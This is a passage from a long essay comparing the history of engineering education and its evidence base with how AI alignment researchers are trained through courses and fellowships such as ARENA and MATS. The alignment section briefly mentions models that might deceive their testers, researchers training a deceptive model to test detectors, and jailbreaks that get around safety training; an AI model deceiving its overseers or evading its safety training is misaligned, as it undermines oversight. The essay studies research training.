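Joseph Bordogna, who ran the NSF's engineering directorate, thought the accreditation rules were part of the problem. ABET still required set amounts of each subject, so a professor could teach a required course without asking whether students remembered it or could use it. Leading colleges also complained that accreditation wasted their time and discouraged experiments. The NSF paid for workshops where companies, deans, professors and engineering societies drew up principles for a new system. ABET approved the resulting criteria, Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000), in 1996. WPI, which ABET had pushed into adopting course requirements, was one of the first two universities to try them. All engineering programmes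 had to use them from 2001.

EC2000 required colleges to show that their graduates could design, whereas the old rules had required them to show that students had taken half a year of analysis and design. The new rules listed 11 learning outcomes, and each college had to collect evidence that its students were achieving them and use the results to improve its teaching. At least seven of the 11 wholly or largely concerned matters other than technical knowledge, such as teamwork, ethics and communication, because industry leaders most often found these lacking.

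The list soon caused trouble of its own. Different inspectors reached different verdicts on similar evidence, and some colleges treated the 11 outcomes as another set of boxes to tick. In 2009 ABET set up a task force to review them. The people it consulted suggested 75 more. The task force proposed cutting the list to six, mainly by removing the outcomes that colleges found hardest to meet or document. That made inspection easier, but a skill can be hard to document and still matter a great deal. After protests, ABET put several of the lost outcomes back in combined form. The final list had seven, and it took effect in 2019:

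| Graduates should be able to | What it replaced in EC2000 |
|---|---|
| Solve complex engineering problems | Applying mathematics and science; identifying and solving problems |
| Design something that meets a need, with regard to safety and wider effects | Designing a system, component or process |
| Communicate with a range of audiences | Communicating effectively |
| Recognise ethical duties and make informed judgments | Ethics; effects on society; contemporary issues |
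| Work in a team that sets goals and meets them | Working in multidisciplinary teams |
| Run experiments and use engineering judgment to draw conclusions | Designing experiments and interpreting data |
| Acquire new knowledge as they need it | Lifelong learning |

The eleventh outcome, using modern engineering tools, is no longer listed separately. Every accredited programme must now claim to teach engineering judgment, which critics such as Eugene Ferguson said colleges had stopped developing.

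### What stayed the same

EC2000 still required a year of mathematics and basic science, but it merged engineering science and design into a single block of a year and a half. ABET now expresses these requirements as 30 and 45 credit hours. It also requires a major design project at the end of the degree, but it does not specify how many of the 45 hours must go to design. A two-semester capstone worth six credits would make up about 5% of a 125-credit degree. The Grinter Report had recommended about a quarter for analysis, design and systems.

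Wulf and Fisher wrote in 2002 that engineering education's centre of gravity had moved "virtually not at all" in fifty years. They were campaigning for reform and EC2000 had only just taken effect, so they may have been too pessimistic. Later accounts describe more open-ended problems, group work and design projects within existing courses. But most students still spend their first two years largely on mathematics, physics and the engineering sciences.

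Professors' careers changed even less. Wulf and Fisher complained that colleges judged engineering professors like science professors, giving them no credit for practising engineering. They compared this to a medical school that did not let its professors treat patients. Capstone instructors are a partial exception. In the 2015 survey, more than half of them had worked outside universities for at least six years, and nearly a quarter held permanent posts off the tenure track. But most departments gave teaching credit for the capstone to a fifth of their professors or fewer. A department could therefore bring design back by assigning it to one or two people, without changing what the other professors did.

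Engineering technology degrees kept more of the practical teaching all along. ABET accredits them through a separate commission, and they generally require less advanced mathematics and more laboratory work. An engineering student might derive the equation for how far a beam sags, while an engineering technology student might take the equation from a handbook, load a real beam and measure the sag. The technology degrees have lower status, and some states make it harder for their graduates to get an engineer's licence. The 2015 capstone survey also went to these programmes, but Howe and colleagues did not reword the questions to suit both kinds of degree until 2025.

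### When AI can write the report

AI can now do much of the analysis, coding and writing in a student project. For the jar opener, it could work out the forces, write the software for a motor, suggest testing the device on an oily lid and draft the final report. In 2015 the final report, the oral presentation and the finished product counted most towards capstone grades. A good report is now much weaker evidence of what the students understand, but ABET still expects a college to show that its graduates can solve complex problems themselves.

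Some instructors have started asking teams to declare how they used AI, keep a record of their decisions and defend the design in person. The written record has the same weakness as a report, because AI can produce both. Other instructors set more ambitious projects, because teams can spend the month they once spent writing code on users and tests.

Some older forms of assessment are less vulnerable to chatbots. WPI's competency examination included an oral defence. MIT's design course replaced its exams with written homework, physical homework and an oral design review before chatbots were common, as MIT MechE's *A Mechanical Engineering Rite of Passage at MIT* describes. Giving a machine 45 seconds to pick up ping-pong balls tests whether it works, whoever did the calculations, but not whether its builder knows why it works.

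Oral examinations take a lot of staff time. Two examiners who together spend half an hour with each of 100 students use 100 hours of staff time, and capstone instructors already say that time is their biggest problem.

Teachers are still working out how to handle generative AI in capstone projects. In *Exploring the Impact of Gen-AI on Team-Based Computing Capstone Projects*, Shakil, Devlin and colleagues (2026) set out to gather evidence that would help colleges align these projects with current professional practice. In early 2025, AI was not among the themes that Howe and colleagues found when capstone instructors described their biggest challenges.

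## Does project and practical work produce better engineers?

Strong evidence shows that students learn more when they do something in class besides listen. Researchers know much less about whether projects, laboratories and industrial jobs make better engineers, because they have concentrated on the outcomes that are easiest to measure.

| Outcome | What the evidence mostly consists of |
|---|---|
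| Examination scores | Well over a hundred controlled comparisons, some of them randomised |
| Passing courses and finishing the degree | Many comparisons for single courses, few for whole degrees |
| Design skill | Students' ratings of themselves |
| Pay and employment | Comparisons between students who chose practical work and students who did not |
| Performance at work | Employers' impressions and a few small studies |

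### Examination scores

Researchers usually report these results in standard deviations, which measure how widely marks spread around the average. If an exam has an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 13, about two thirds of the students score between 57 and 83. On that exam, a gain of half a standard deviation is six or seven marks.

*Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies that compared traditional lectures in undergraduate courses with classes that spent at least part of their time on active learning. The active learning ranged from answering a quick question with a handheld clicker to working in a studio with no lectures. In the 158 studies that compared results on the same or equivalent tests, students in the active classes scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on average.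 At that rate, a student who would have ranked in the middle of a lectured class would, if taught actively, have beaten 68% of it.

Stronger students or better teachers in the active classes don't seem to explain the gain. The 16 studies that assigned students at random, or had them take both kinds of class, found a gain of 0.51. The gain was about the same whether or not the researchers controlled for who was teaching.

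These checks do not rule out teachers' enthusiasm as an explanation, since a teacher trying a new method may work harder at it than at the old lectures. The teachers who used active learning in these studies had all volunteered. Freeman and colleagues accept that students might gain less if colleges made everyone teach this way.

They also covered only class sessions, leaving out laboratories and homework. Discussing a beam problem with a classmate for ten minutes counts as active learning, but it has little in common with a two-semester capstone project.

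The evidence on projects themselves is thinner. Hidayat, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Two Decades of Project-Based Learning in Engineering Education*, found 16 usable controlled studies and calculated an average gain of 0.315 standard deviations, with a likely range of 0.13 to 0.50. They wrongly took this to mean that projects explain about 31% of the variation in students' thinking skills. With two groups of equal size, a difference of 0.315 explains only about 2%. The gain is still worthwhile, since it puts the average project student ahead of about 62% of the comparison group.

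The 16 studies cover an odd mix of students, including visual communication students in China and gifted students learning Scratch, a programming language for beginners. Project students did worse in three of the studies. The largest study, in Chile, compared 421 students with 413 others and found a gain of only 0.16. Small studies with large gains may therefore have raised the average, although the researchers' own test found no sign of this.

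In problem-based learning, a close relative of project work, students start from a problem and look for the knowledge they need to solve it. Most of the research comes from medicine and related fields. Amoa-Danquah and Carbonneau (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Reviews on Problem-Based Learning and Its Effectiveness*, examined 22 studies and found that problem-based learning improved engagement, critical thinking and professional skills, but had mixed effects on theoretical knowledge. Defenders of engineering science feared roughly this trade-off between practical skills and theory.

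Pharmacy schools have run randomised trials of problem-based learning, lasting from about seven months to two years. *The effect of problem-based learning on improving problem-solving* combines eight of them, with 1,819 students, and reports a very large gain in problem-solving of 1.12 standard deviations. But the likely range is 0.25 to 1.99, and 1,320 of the students were in a single trial.

### Staying in the degree

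Active learning also reduced failure. In the 67 studies that reported failure rates, 33.8% of students in lecture courses failed, compared with 21.8% in active-learning courses. "Failing" usually included withdrawing or getting a D. About 3,500 fewer of the 29,300 students in lecture courses would have failed at the lower rate.

None of these 67 studies assigned students at random. A teacher who gives marks for group work may also fail fewer students without teaching them more, though the test results make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. The test results may understate the benefit, because weak students were more likely to drop out of the lectured courses, which would have raised the average score of those who stayed.

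*The Effect of a First-Year Integrated Engineering Curriculum on Graduation Rates* (2004) followed students from Connections, a first-year programme that linked their courses and encouraged them to study as a group. The programme recruited "average" students in 1994 and 1995. They graduated at a significantly higher rate than their peers, and later said the programme had helped them a lot.

This is better evidence than the 86% improvement claimed for Drexel's first-year programme, because the researchers followed students to graduation. But students who agree to join a special programme may be more determined than those who do not. Connections also changed two things at once, so the friendships may have done as much as the linked courses to keep students in engineering. A college with more applicants than places could deal with the first problem by assigning places by lottery and following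 all the applicants, including those who did not get a place.

Students may also stay because they enjoy the work. Heller and colleagues (2026) reviewed meta-analyses of how teaching affects motivation and attitudes in science, engineering and medicine. They thought student-centred teaching looked promising, but the effects varied widely, and few researchers had asked about enjoyment or boredom.

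### How good graduates think they are

The largest study of what graduates can do is Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein (2006), *Engineering Change*. ABET commissioned it to find out whether the EC2000 rules were working. The researchers surveyed engineering graduates of 40 colleges, about 5,500 from 1994, before the rules, and 4,330 from 2004. Between a third and just over two fifths of those contacted replied.

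Each graduate rated their own ability at the time of graduation on a scale from 1 to 5. After allowing for differences in the students' backgrounds and colleges, the researchers found that the class of 2004 rated itself higher on all nine skills they measured:

| Skill | 1994 graduates | 2004 graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Applying mathematics and science | 4.02 | 4.07 |
| Design and problem-solving | 3.67 | 3.89 |
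| Working in groups | 3.83 | 4.22 |
| Awareness of societal and global issues | 2.95 | 3.65 |

The first of these gains is only 0.07 standard deviations, while the last is 0.80. The first was still welcome news for ABET, because some professors had worried that teamwork and design would crowd out mathematics.

However, the 2004 students rated their skills shortly before they graduated, while the 1994 graduates had to remember how good theirs had been ten years earlier. After a decade at work, an engineer knows how much there was to learn about running a meeting or dealing with a regulator, and may rate their younger self lower for it. Few would have discovered a similar gap in their calculus, so the pattern in the table could appear even if the teaching had not improved.

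The researchers defended self-ratings by pointing out that such ratings usually correlate with test scores at 0.5 to 0.7. They had also planned to compare scores on the Fundamentals of Engineering examination, which graduates take as a step towards a licence, but could not get permission to use them. That comparison would at least have shown whether graduates' mathematics and science had declined.

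The 1,622 employers surveyed in the study were less positive. They reported modest improvements in teamwork and communication over the previous seven to ten years, but thought problem-solving had declined slightly, as had graduates' understanding of the organisational, cultural and environmental limits on their work. Graduates had reported their largest gain in an area close to that last one. Employers were relying on memory too, and large companies that recruited nationally were more positive than small local ones. Still, the disagreement between the two surveys makes it hard to put much trust in self-ratings.

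Between half and two thirds of professors said they were using more group work, design projects and similar methods, but it is less clear that EC2000 caused this. In *Measuring the Impact of Professional Accreditation on Student Experiences and Learning Outcomes*, Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues (2007) used the same surveys to study 48 degree programmes that had put off their first review under the new rules. If the rules had caused the changes, these programmes should have lagged behind. They had changed about as much as the others, and their students reported more collaborative learning than students elsewhere.

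Volkwein and colleagues read this as a sign that accreditation was bringing all programmes up to a common standard. Colleges that had postponed the review may have been preparing for it. But employers, the National Science Foundation and the professors themselves could also have been pushing in that direction already. Only 28% of professors said ABET had been a moderate or strong influence on changes in their own courses.

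Direct tests of design skill are rare because they require a realistic task and judges who don't know which training each participant had. Research in schools has come closer to such tests. *The Effects of Integrated STEM Education* (2025), a meta-analysis of teaching that combines science, technology, engineering and mathematics, found only a small effect on pupils' performance in problem-solving tasks.

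### Real and simulated laboratories

Virtual laboratories replace equipment with simulations. Colleges like them because they are cheap and safe, and because students can repeat an experiment as often as they want. Li and Liang (2024), in *Effectiveness of virtual laboratory in engineering education*, combined 46 comparisons from 22 publications and found that students with virtual laboratories did better by 0.69 standard deviations, which seems to count against real laboratories.

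The figure is not very trustworthy. Results varied enormously between comparisons, and unfavourable studies appeared to be missing from the published record. Some comparisons measured the same students before and after they used the simulation, which shows that they learned something from it, but not that they learned more than they would have at a bench. The reported gain in motivation was 3.57 standard deviations, which would make the average student in a virtual laboratory more motivated than 99.9% of the others. In one of the more ordinary comparisons, in industrial robotics, the 150 students who used the simulation averaged 85 marks, and the 90 students without it averaged just under 83.

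A written test also favours the simulation, because both deal with theory. A simulated steel bar stretches exactly as the equations predict, but a real one may slip in the grips, and the student has to notice that the machine, not the steel, caused the strange reading. Li and Liang conclude that virtual laboratories cannot fully replace real ones. They also mention a 1994 study in which students who ran a simulation first needed less time in the real laboratory and asked for help less often. Using simulations to prepare students for the real laboratory therefore seems sensible.

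### Cooperative education, pay and performance at work

Students who take industrial jobs during their degree tend to do well afterwards. In *The Impact of Cooperative Education on Academic Performance and Compensation of Engineering Majors*, Blair, Millea and Hammer (2004) found that students with three terms of cooperative work had better grades and higher starting salaries than other students, but took longer to finish their degrees.

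Herman Schneider noticed something similar at Lehigh more than a century ago, and the same difficulty remains. In the National Academy of Engineering's collection, Thomas Akins lists the selection of workers as one of the two things employers value most about cooperative education. Colleges may also require students to meet a minimum standard at work. So students who complete these courses have usually already impressed several people.

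Selection alone can produce a convincing difference in pay. In a hypothetical class of 1,000 students, half are strong and will start on $80,000, and half are weaker and will start on $70,000, whatever they do at college. If 60% of the strong students and 20% of the weaker ones take the cooperative course, its graduates will earn an average of $77,500 and the others about $73,300. The course appears to add more than $4,000 a year, even though it had no effect on anyone's pay.

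*Engineering Change* dealt with part of this problem by controlling for admission test scores, school grades and family income. Internships, cooperative jobs and design competitions still had a positive effect on at least six of the nine skills. But these effects were smaller than those of classroom experiences, especially clear teaching, instructor feedback and working with other students. Test scores and family income do not measure ambition, and the skills were again self-rated.

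Employers' opinions are easier to find than results. In a 2004 survey that Akins cites, 74% of college graduates and 52% of employers thought relevant work experience was the most important factor in getting a job. That belief may lead some students to take these courses, but an employer can prefer experienced applicants simply because someone else has already tried them out.

Researchers have measured performance at work less than any other outcome, although it matters most. Christopher Magee's praise for graduates of cooperative programmes, for example, was only a personal judgement.

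A proper study would be slow but not impossibly large. If practical training improved performance by 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 175 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, though. If supervisors agreed only as well as the two halves of the Westinghouse foremen did in Thorndike's study, each group would need about 360 engineers. Researchers would also have to wait several years for the results, whereas most studies of teaching end with the course.

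The wait could change the answer in either direction. Students may forget what they learned for a test, or find a use for a project only when they meet a similar problem at work. *University students’ subjective experiences with problem-based learning and associated generic skills* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which problem-based learning helped students retain knowledge long term, but adds that nobody is sure which features are responsible.

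### When open problems are too hard to learn from

Some psychologists think beginners should not start with open problems. In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that novices learn more when a teacher fully shows them how to do something. Their main evidence came from experiments with worked examples, which are problems with the whole solution written out.

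Sweller and Graham Cooper had tried this with algebra in 1985. Some students solved a series of problems, while others studied a worked example before each similar problem. The second group spent less time learning, and later solved problems of the same kind faster and with fewer mistakes. Barbieri and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 55 studies and found an average gain of 0.48 standard deviations. Freeman and colleagues found almost exactly the same gain for active learning, which at first sight seems to be the opposite approach.

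Sweller's explanation is that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. The four-metre beam with a wall at one end and a prop at the other is an example. A beginner who has to find the force on the prop writes down two equations, sees three unknowns and starts shuffling symbols. Remembering the goal, the equations and what they have already tried leaves little attention for the key idea, that the propped end of the beam does not move. They may get the answer without noticing why it is right. An experienced engineer recognises the situation at once and has attention to spare.

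A worked example takes away the search, so that the student can think about the reasons for each step. The teacher can then withdraw help gradually:

1. The student studies the full solution for a load of 40 kN spread along the beam, where the prop carries 15 kN, and explains why the rise must cancel the sag.
2. The teacher puts the whole 40 kN in the middle of the beam and works out how far the free end would sag. The student completes the solution and finds that the prop now carries 12.5 kN.
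3. The student solves a third beam with no help.
4. The student gets a question with no single answer, such as whether a builder should move the prop, add steel or pay for better foundations.

Guidance that helps beginners can hinder them if it continues too long. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (2001), Slava Kalyuga and colleagues studied trade apprentices who were learning to program industrial controls. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples, but after further training they learned more by solving problems. Reading explanations they no longer needed took up attention they could have spent on practice.

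A teacher should withdraw guidance when the student can do without it, and that point varies by student and topic. A final-year student may be ready for an open problem about beams but still need worked examples in control theory. Kalyuga and Sweller later tested a quick way to judge whether a student is ready, in which they showed students a problem briefly and asked only for their first step. Someone who knows the subject will often skip straight to a late stage of the solution.

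Supporters of problem-based learning reply that few good teachers leave students to flounder. These teachers provide questions, hints, short lectures and regular meetings with a tutor. *在线环境下项目式学习设计的优化研究*, a Chinese meta-analysis of 31 studies of online projects, found an overall gain of 0.69 standard deviations. Projects with three or five kinds of support did best, and those with six did less well. The exact numbers are probably partly due to chance, but the pattern fits the idea that students can get too much help as well as too little.

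This also explains how active learning and worked examples can both succeed. In a typical active class, the teacher explains something, students try a short problem, and the teacher corrects them a few minutes later. Freeman and colleagues found that active learning worked about as well in introductory courses as in advanced ones, which would be surprising if the beginners had worked without guidance.

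There is some evidence for letting students try a problem before they are taught how to solve it. In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies that compared this approach with teaching the lesson first. Students who tried the problem first understood the material better, by 0.36 standard deviations, and the approach worked best when the teacher built the lesson on the students' own failed attempts. This fits Charles Mann's view that students should work with machines before learning the theory. But the students in these studies always got the explanation soon afterwards, so the result may not apply to an engineering student who struggles with a machine in the first year and learns the theory in the third.

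The experiments on worked examples are also limited, because most used short problems with one right answer and tested students soon afterwards. A teacher can write out a full solution to a beam problem, but not to the question of what a charity's jar opener should do, because students have to find out what the users need. The research is a good reason to teach beam theory before asking students to design a bridge, but not a reason to drop the design project.

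## How are alignment researchers trained now?

Worked examples need a teacher who already knows the solution, and in much of alignment research nobody does. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. One might train a model to deceive people, then check whether a new detection method catches it. Another might trace the steps inside a model that led to a particular answer. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes two especially hard cases: work that people cannot check efficiently, and models that might try to deceive their testers.

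Many researchers call the field preparadigmatic, meaning that they do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* gives this as a reason for alignment researchers to be unusually good at the philosophy of science. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) estimated how often experienced researchers agree on which of two research proposals is better. The estimate was 77%, where guessing would give 50%, even after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and Baig's team had kept only the judgments the researchers felt strongly about.

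The label suits some parts of the field better than others. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, point out that deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) already have public benchmarks. Teams working on jailbreaks can therefore compare their results, but teams trying to get a model to reveal what it knows, when nobody can check the answer, have no shared way to compare theirs. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, accepts that something like a paradigm has begun to form, but thinks it has formed around the wrong problems.

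### Courses, fellowships, doctorates and jobs

People who can already program often start with a skills course. ARENA, a five-week course in London, covers neural networks, the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and methods of testing models, and ends with a week of projects. Participants work through set exercises in pairs and ask a teaching assistant for help when they get stuck. On one day they build GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch.

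MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Each fellow works full-time on a project under a mentor from an AI company, a government institute or a non-profit. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, houses and feeds them, and gives those on technical projects up to $16,000 a month for computing.

Anthropic runs a similar fellowship. It planned the pilot for 10 to 15 people over six months. The programme now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

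| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10–12 weeks, plus 6–12 months for most | 4 months | 5 weeks |
| Intake | 120 in summer 2026 | Over 200 since early 2025 | 27 in May 2026 |
| Applicants accepted | About 5% | No figure given | 5–6% |
| Supervision | About 1.2 fellows per mentor | Mentors from Anthropic, no ratio given | Four teaching assistants, in rotation |
| What participants produce | A research plan, a poster and often a paper | Usually a paper | Exercises and a one-week project |
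| Afterwards | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field | Over 35% joined Anthropic | 6 of 26 had jobs in the field |

The ratio of mentors to fellows at MATS looks better than it is, because most mentors have other jobs and meet each fellow for about an hour a week. Many other fellowships are even harder to get into, accepting fewer than 3% of applicants (Żurek, 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*). Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026.

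A doctorate takes much longer, usually four to six years, and the student has to satisfy examiners from an established subject such as computer science. Nobody seems to have published intake, admission or career figures for alignment doctoral students as a group. Many people now combine a doctorate with a short programme. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's 2026 course, 12 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and the cohort's fields included neuroscience and particle physics. Anthropic does not require its fellows to have a doctorate.

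Some people learn the work inside an AI company. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the companies separate research from implementation. An engineer in an implementation role might have to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at writing code. Teichman concluded that nobody can study this work outside the companies, which mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. This route has no fixed length, and outsiders cannot see how many people take it.

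### One fellow at MATS

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data. MATS used a language model to screen out those who clearly fell short and to grade the rest. For experimental projects, research skills counted for 50% of the grade, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. If the grading put a physics graduate's research in the "distant" category, MATS multiplied her research mark by 0.6. This would have reduced her total by a fifth if her marks on all three parts had been equal beforehand.

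About 600 applicants went on to the mentors, who often set interviews and tests of their own. Nearly 400 took a test of research taste, the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. They had to evaluate an imaginary research direction involving nanobots. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors wanted 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. The mentors apparently knew the scores, which may have influenced their choices. MATS made about 120 offers.

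The physicist works with a group of mentors that MATS's *Summer 2026* calls the "megastream". She starts with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research (a safety non-profit) and elsewhere describe projects they want done. She has about a week to try some out before listing her preferences. In the second week MATS assigns her a project, and the researcher who proposed it becomes her main mentor.

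From then on she meets her mentor and collaborators every week. In a typical meeting they might go through her latest results and decide which experiment to run next. She also talks most weeks to a research manager, who helps when the project stalls. An hour a week with her mentor adds up to 12 hours over the programme, out of about 480 hours of work, though she can send questions between meetings.

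She chose her project from a list that experienced researchers had already filtered. Other fellows get more or less choice. In MATS's *Autumn 2026* listings, a cybersecurity group assigns the direction and lets the fellow decide how to pursue it. A biosecurity mentor invites ideas he has not thought of and lets a fellow try several in the first week.

Halfway through the MATS program, a fellow submits a research plan, and at the end she presents a poster. She can then apply for a 6-to-12-month extension. MATS decides based on her mentor's endorsement and a blind review of her plan and poster (MATS, 2026). About three quarters of fellows continue. Megastream projects usually end in a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, often finished during the extension. By the end of the extension, her mentor has watched her work for up to 15 months and can tell an employer a good deal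 about her.

### What employers say is scarce

Employers have plenty of junior applicants and too few senior people to supervise them. Teichman's interviewees said each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so they look for candidates who need very little supervision. They give most weight to their own experience of working with a candidate, or to that of a trusted colleague. Letters from academics count for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

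Teichman calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Yet the organisations he spoke to mostly wanted "iterators", people who run experiments quickly within somebody else's research programme. They expected people who can start new programmes to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine experiments. Africa (2026) goes further in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* and wants funders to stop paying for extra people to run experiments.

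This evidence consists mostly of opinions. Teichman describes his report as impressions, not a quantitative study. He had not formally checked how well an earlier MATS report, from 2024, predicted what employers would want. MATS also has an interest in the answer, since it trains people for these jobs. Żurek agrees that senior researchers and research managers are scarce, but she relies partly on Teichman's interviews and warns that many available sources are outdated or unreliable.

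In winter 2024–25, places at MATS were scarcer than willing mentors. MATS expected to have about 80 places, but 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows. Good mentors may still have been scarce, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, says strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. Figures on how long senior jobs stay vacant, and why searches fail, would be better evidence of whether the field is short of mentors than either the MATS figures or Kidd's view.

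### How people acquire research taste

Neel Nanda, who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, thinks research taste is mostly learned. In *My Research Process* (2025) he defines it as the judgment behind every open-ended decision in a project, from choosing the problem to deciding whether an odd result is worth another week of work. Beginners learn it slowly because they get little feedback. A researcher may find out within a day whether an experiment was well designed, but may need months to find out whether the idea behind it was good.

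A mentor can shorten the wait. Nanda's method runs like this:

1. Before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or B, the student writes down what the mentor will say and why.
2. The student asks.
3. If the answer is a surprise, the student looks for what the mentor knew or noticed that they had missed.
4. The student explains the mentor's reasoning back in their own words and asks what is still wrong with it.

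A student who predicts a mentor's judgment five times a week gets 60 corrections in 12 weeks, while the project may not have produced one clear result in that time. But the student is learning to predict the mentor, who may be wrong. Since experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are better, students of two good mentors could develop different tastes. Nanda accepts that mentors are fallible, and also recommends recording predictions and comparing them with what happens.

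After the summer 2023 programme, 61% of fellows told MATS that at least half of its value had come from their mentor. When a 2025 survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them, the most common answer was better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. *Where do MATS alumni go?* wrongly concludes from these numbers that alumni named skill less often than connections or a better CV, although the three social benefits together had 75 mentions.

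Wentworth doubts that a short programme can be enough. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) he imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who both join a programme like MATS. Alice spends months working on how to elicit a model's latent knowledge. She learns why the problem is so hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves into policy. Bob picks an easier problem and soon gets results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people working on easy problems, even if everyone is honest and hard-working.

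His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past the doctorate. He had tried training people instead, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He doesn't think they need the doctorate itself, and he has only an undergraduate degree. But he assumes that most alignment research avoids the important problems, and he offers no record of the people he tried to train. The physicists who impressed him included some who had chosen to attend a conference on alignment theory.

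Nanda and Wentworth could both be right. Twelve weekly meetings will not teach anyone the mathematics they should have learned over several years, and a physicist who knows the mathematics may still pick poor projects if nobody points out that they are poor. The open letter's proposal to teach researchers how sciences work and go wrong might also help them choose better projects, but nobody seems to have tested it.

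### Do the programmes work?

The programmes mostly count jobs and papers. MATS has 631 alumni, who have produced more than 215 publications. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship. In an earlier job advertisement, it said that over 80% had produced papers. The earlier figure may be higher because producing a paper is easier than publishing one, or because the programme has since grown. None of these figures measures whether the research mattered, so Wentworth's Bob would count as a success in all of them.

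Job figures can also overstate a programme's effect. Six of ARENA's 26 participants had full-time jobs in the field lined up when they finished, but ARENA reports that all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them as a direct result of attending.

The larger problem is separating a programme's effect from its selection of keen people. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA and Anthropic's, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. In a MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway.

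Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get good people into the field sooner. In an earlier survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. He also quoted the founder of Apollo Research, a safety organisation, who said it would not exist without MATS. These outcomes are reasonable to care about, but the evidence for them still depends on what participants think would have happened otherwise.

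Thomas-Walters suggests comparing the careers of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed, 18 months after the decision. Programmes already have the application scores, and career outcomes are mostly public. The two groups are probably similar, because applications are a poor guide to performance. In three MATS cohorts, applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings, though MATS could check this only for the people it admitted.

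A critic who had worked on another programme, ML4Good, objected that such courses exist mainly for their three or so best participants, who would never be near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. If both are right, a study of applicants near the cut-off would show whether to offer more places, but not whether the programme should exist.

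One cohort would also be too small. In summer 2026 MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. If 75% of those with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list were working in the field 18 months later, a standard statistical test would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. With three cohorts of that size, the chance would be over 90%. However, some people on the waiting list would probably join other fellowships, so the study would partly compare MATS with those fellowships.

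## What did each way of training engineers pass on well, and does it carry over to alignment?

Apprenticeship, engineering science and project courses each taught some things well and others badly, and each depended on conditions that did not always hold.

| | Apprenticeship | Engineering science | Project courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on well | A feel for materials and machines, and how a whole job runs | Principles that still apply when the machine is new | Deciding what to build when data are missing |
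| Passed on badly | Why a method works and where it will fail | Design, production and how companies work | Theory, unless students already had it |
| Needed | Experienced people with time to teach, varied work, and mistakes that showed | Theory that stayed true long enough to teach, and employers willing to teach the rest | Some theory first, real problems, and many hours of staff time |

The last column is the least certain, because researchers have mostly asked students to rate their own design skill.

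Nobody seems to have used this history to plan the training of alignment researchers, though some people have borrowed from engineering for other purposes. For example, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and draws on engineers' theories of risk to criticise them. Any lesson about training is therefore an inference that depends on whether alignment research meets the conditions in the table.

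### Masters to copy

A young man working on the Erie Canal had good reason to copy the engineers above him, because boats eventually travelled on the canal they built. Alignment researchers have solved smaller problems, such as making a model lie less often on a public test, and a beginner can copy their methods. But nobody has yet shown how to make a system reliably do what its overseers intend when it is far more capable than they are. On that problem, a beginner has to trust senior researchers' judgment before anyone knows whether it is good.

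The TASTE study gives some idea of how far researchers share that judgment. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them read each set of three AI-written proposals and scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then discussed their scores in pairs and could change them. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the conversation.

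The researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Only those who felt strongly after talking did clearly better than chance, at 68%, and they accounted for 65 of the 353 comparisons. To get the 77% figure, Baig's team selected further, keeping 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues report that a more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

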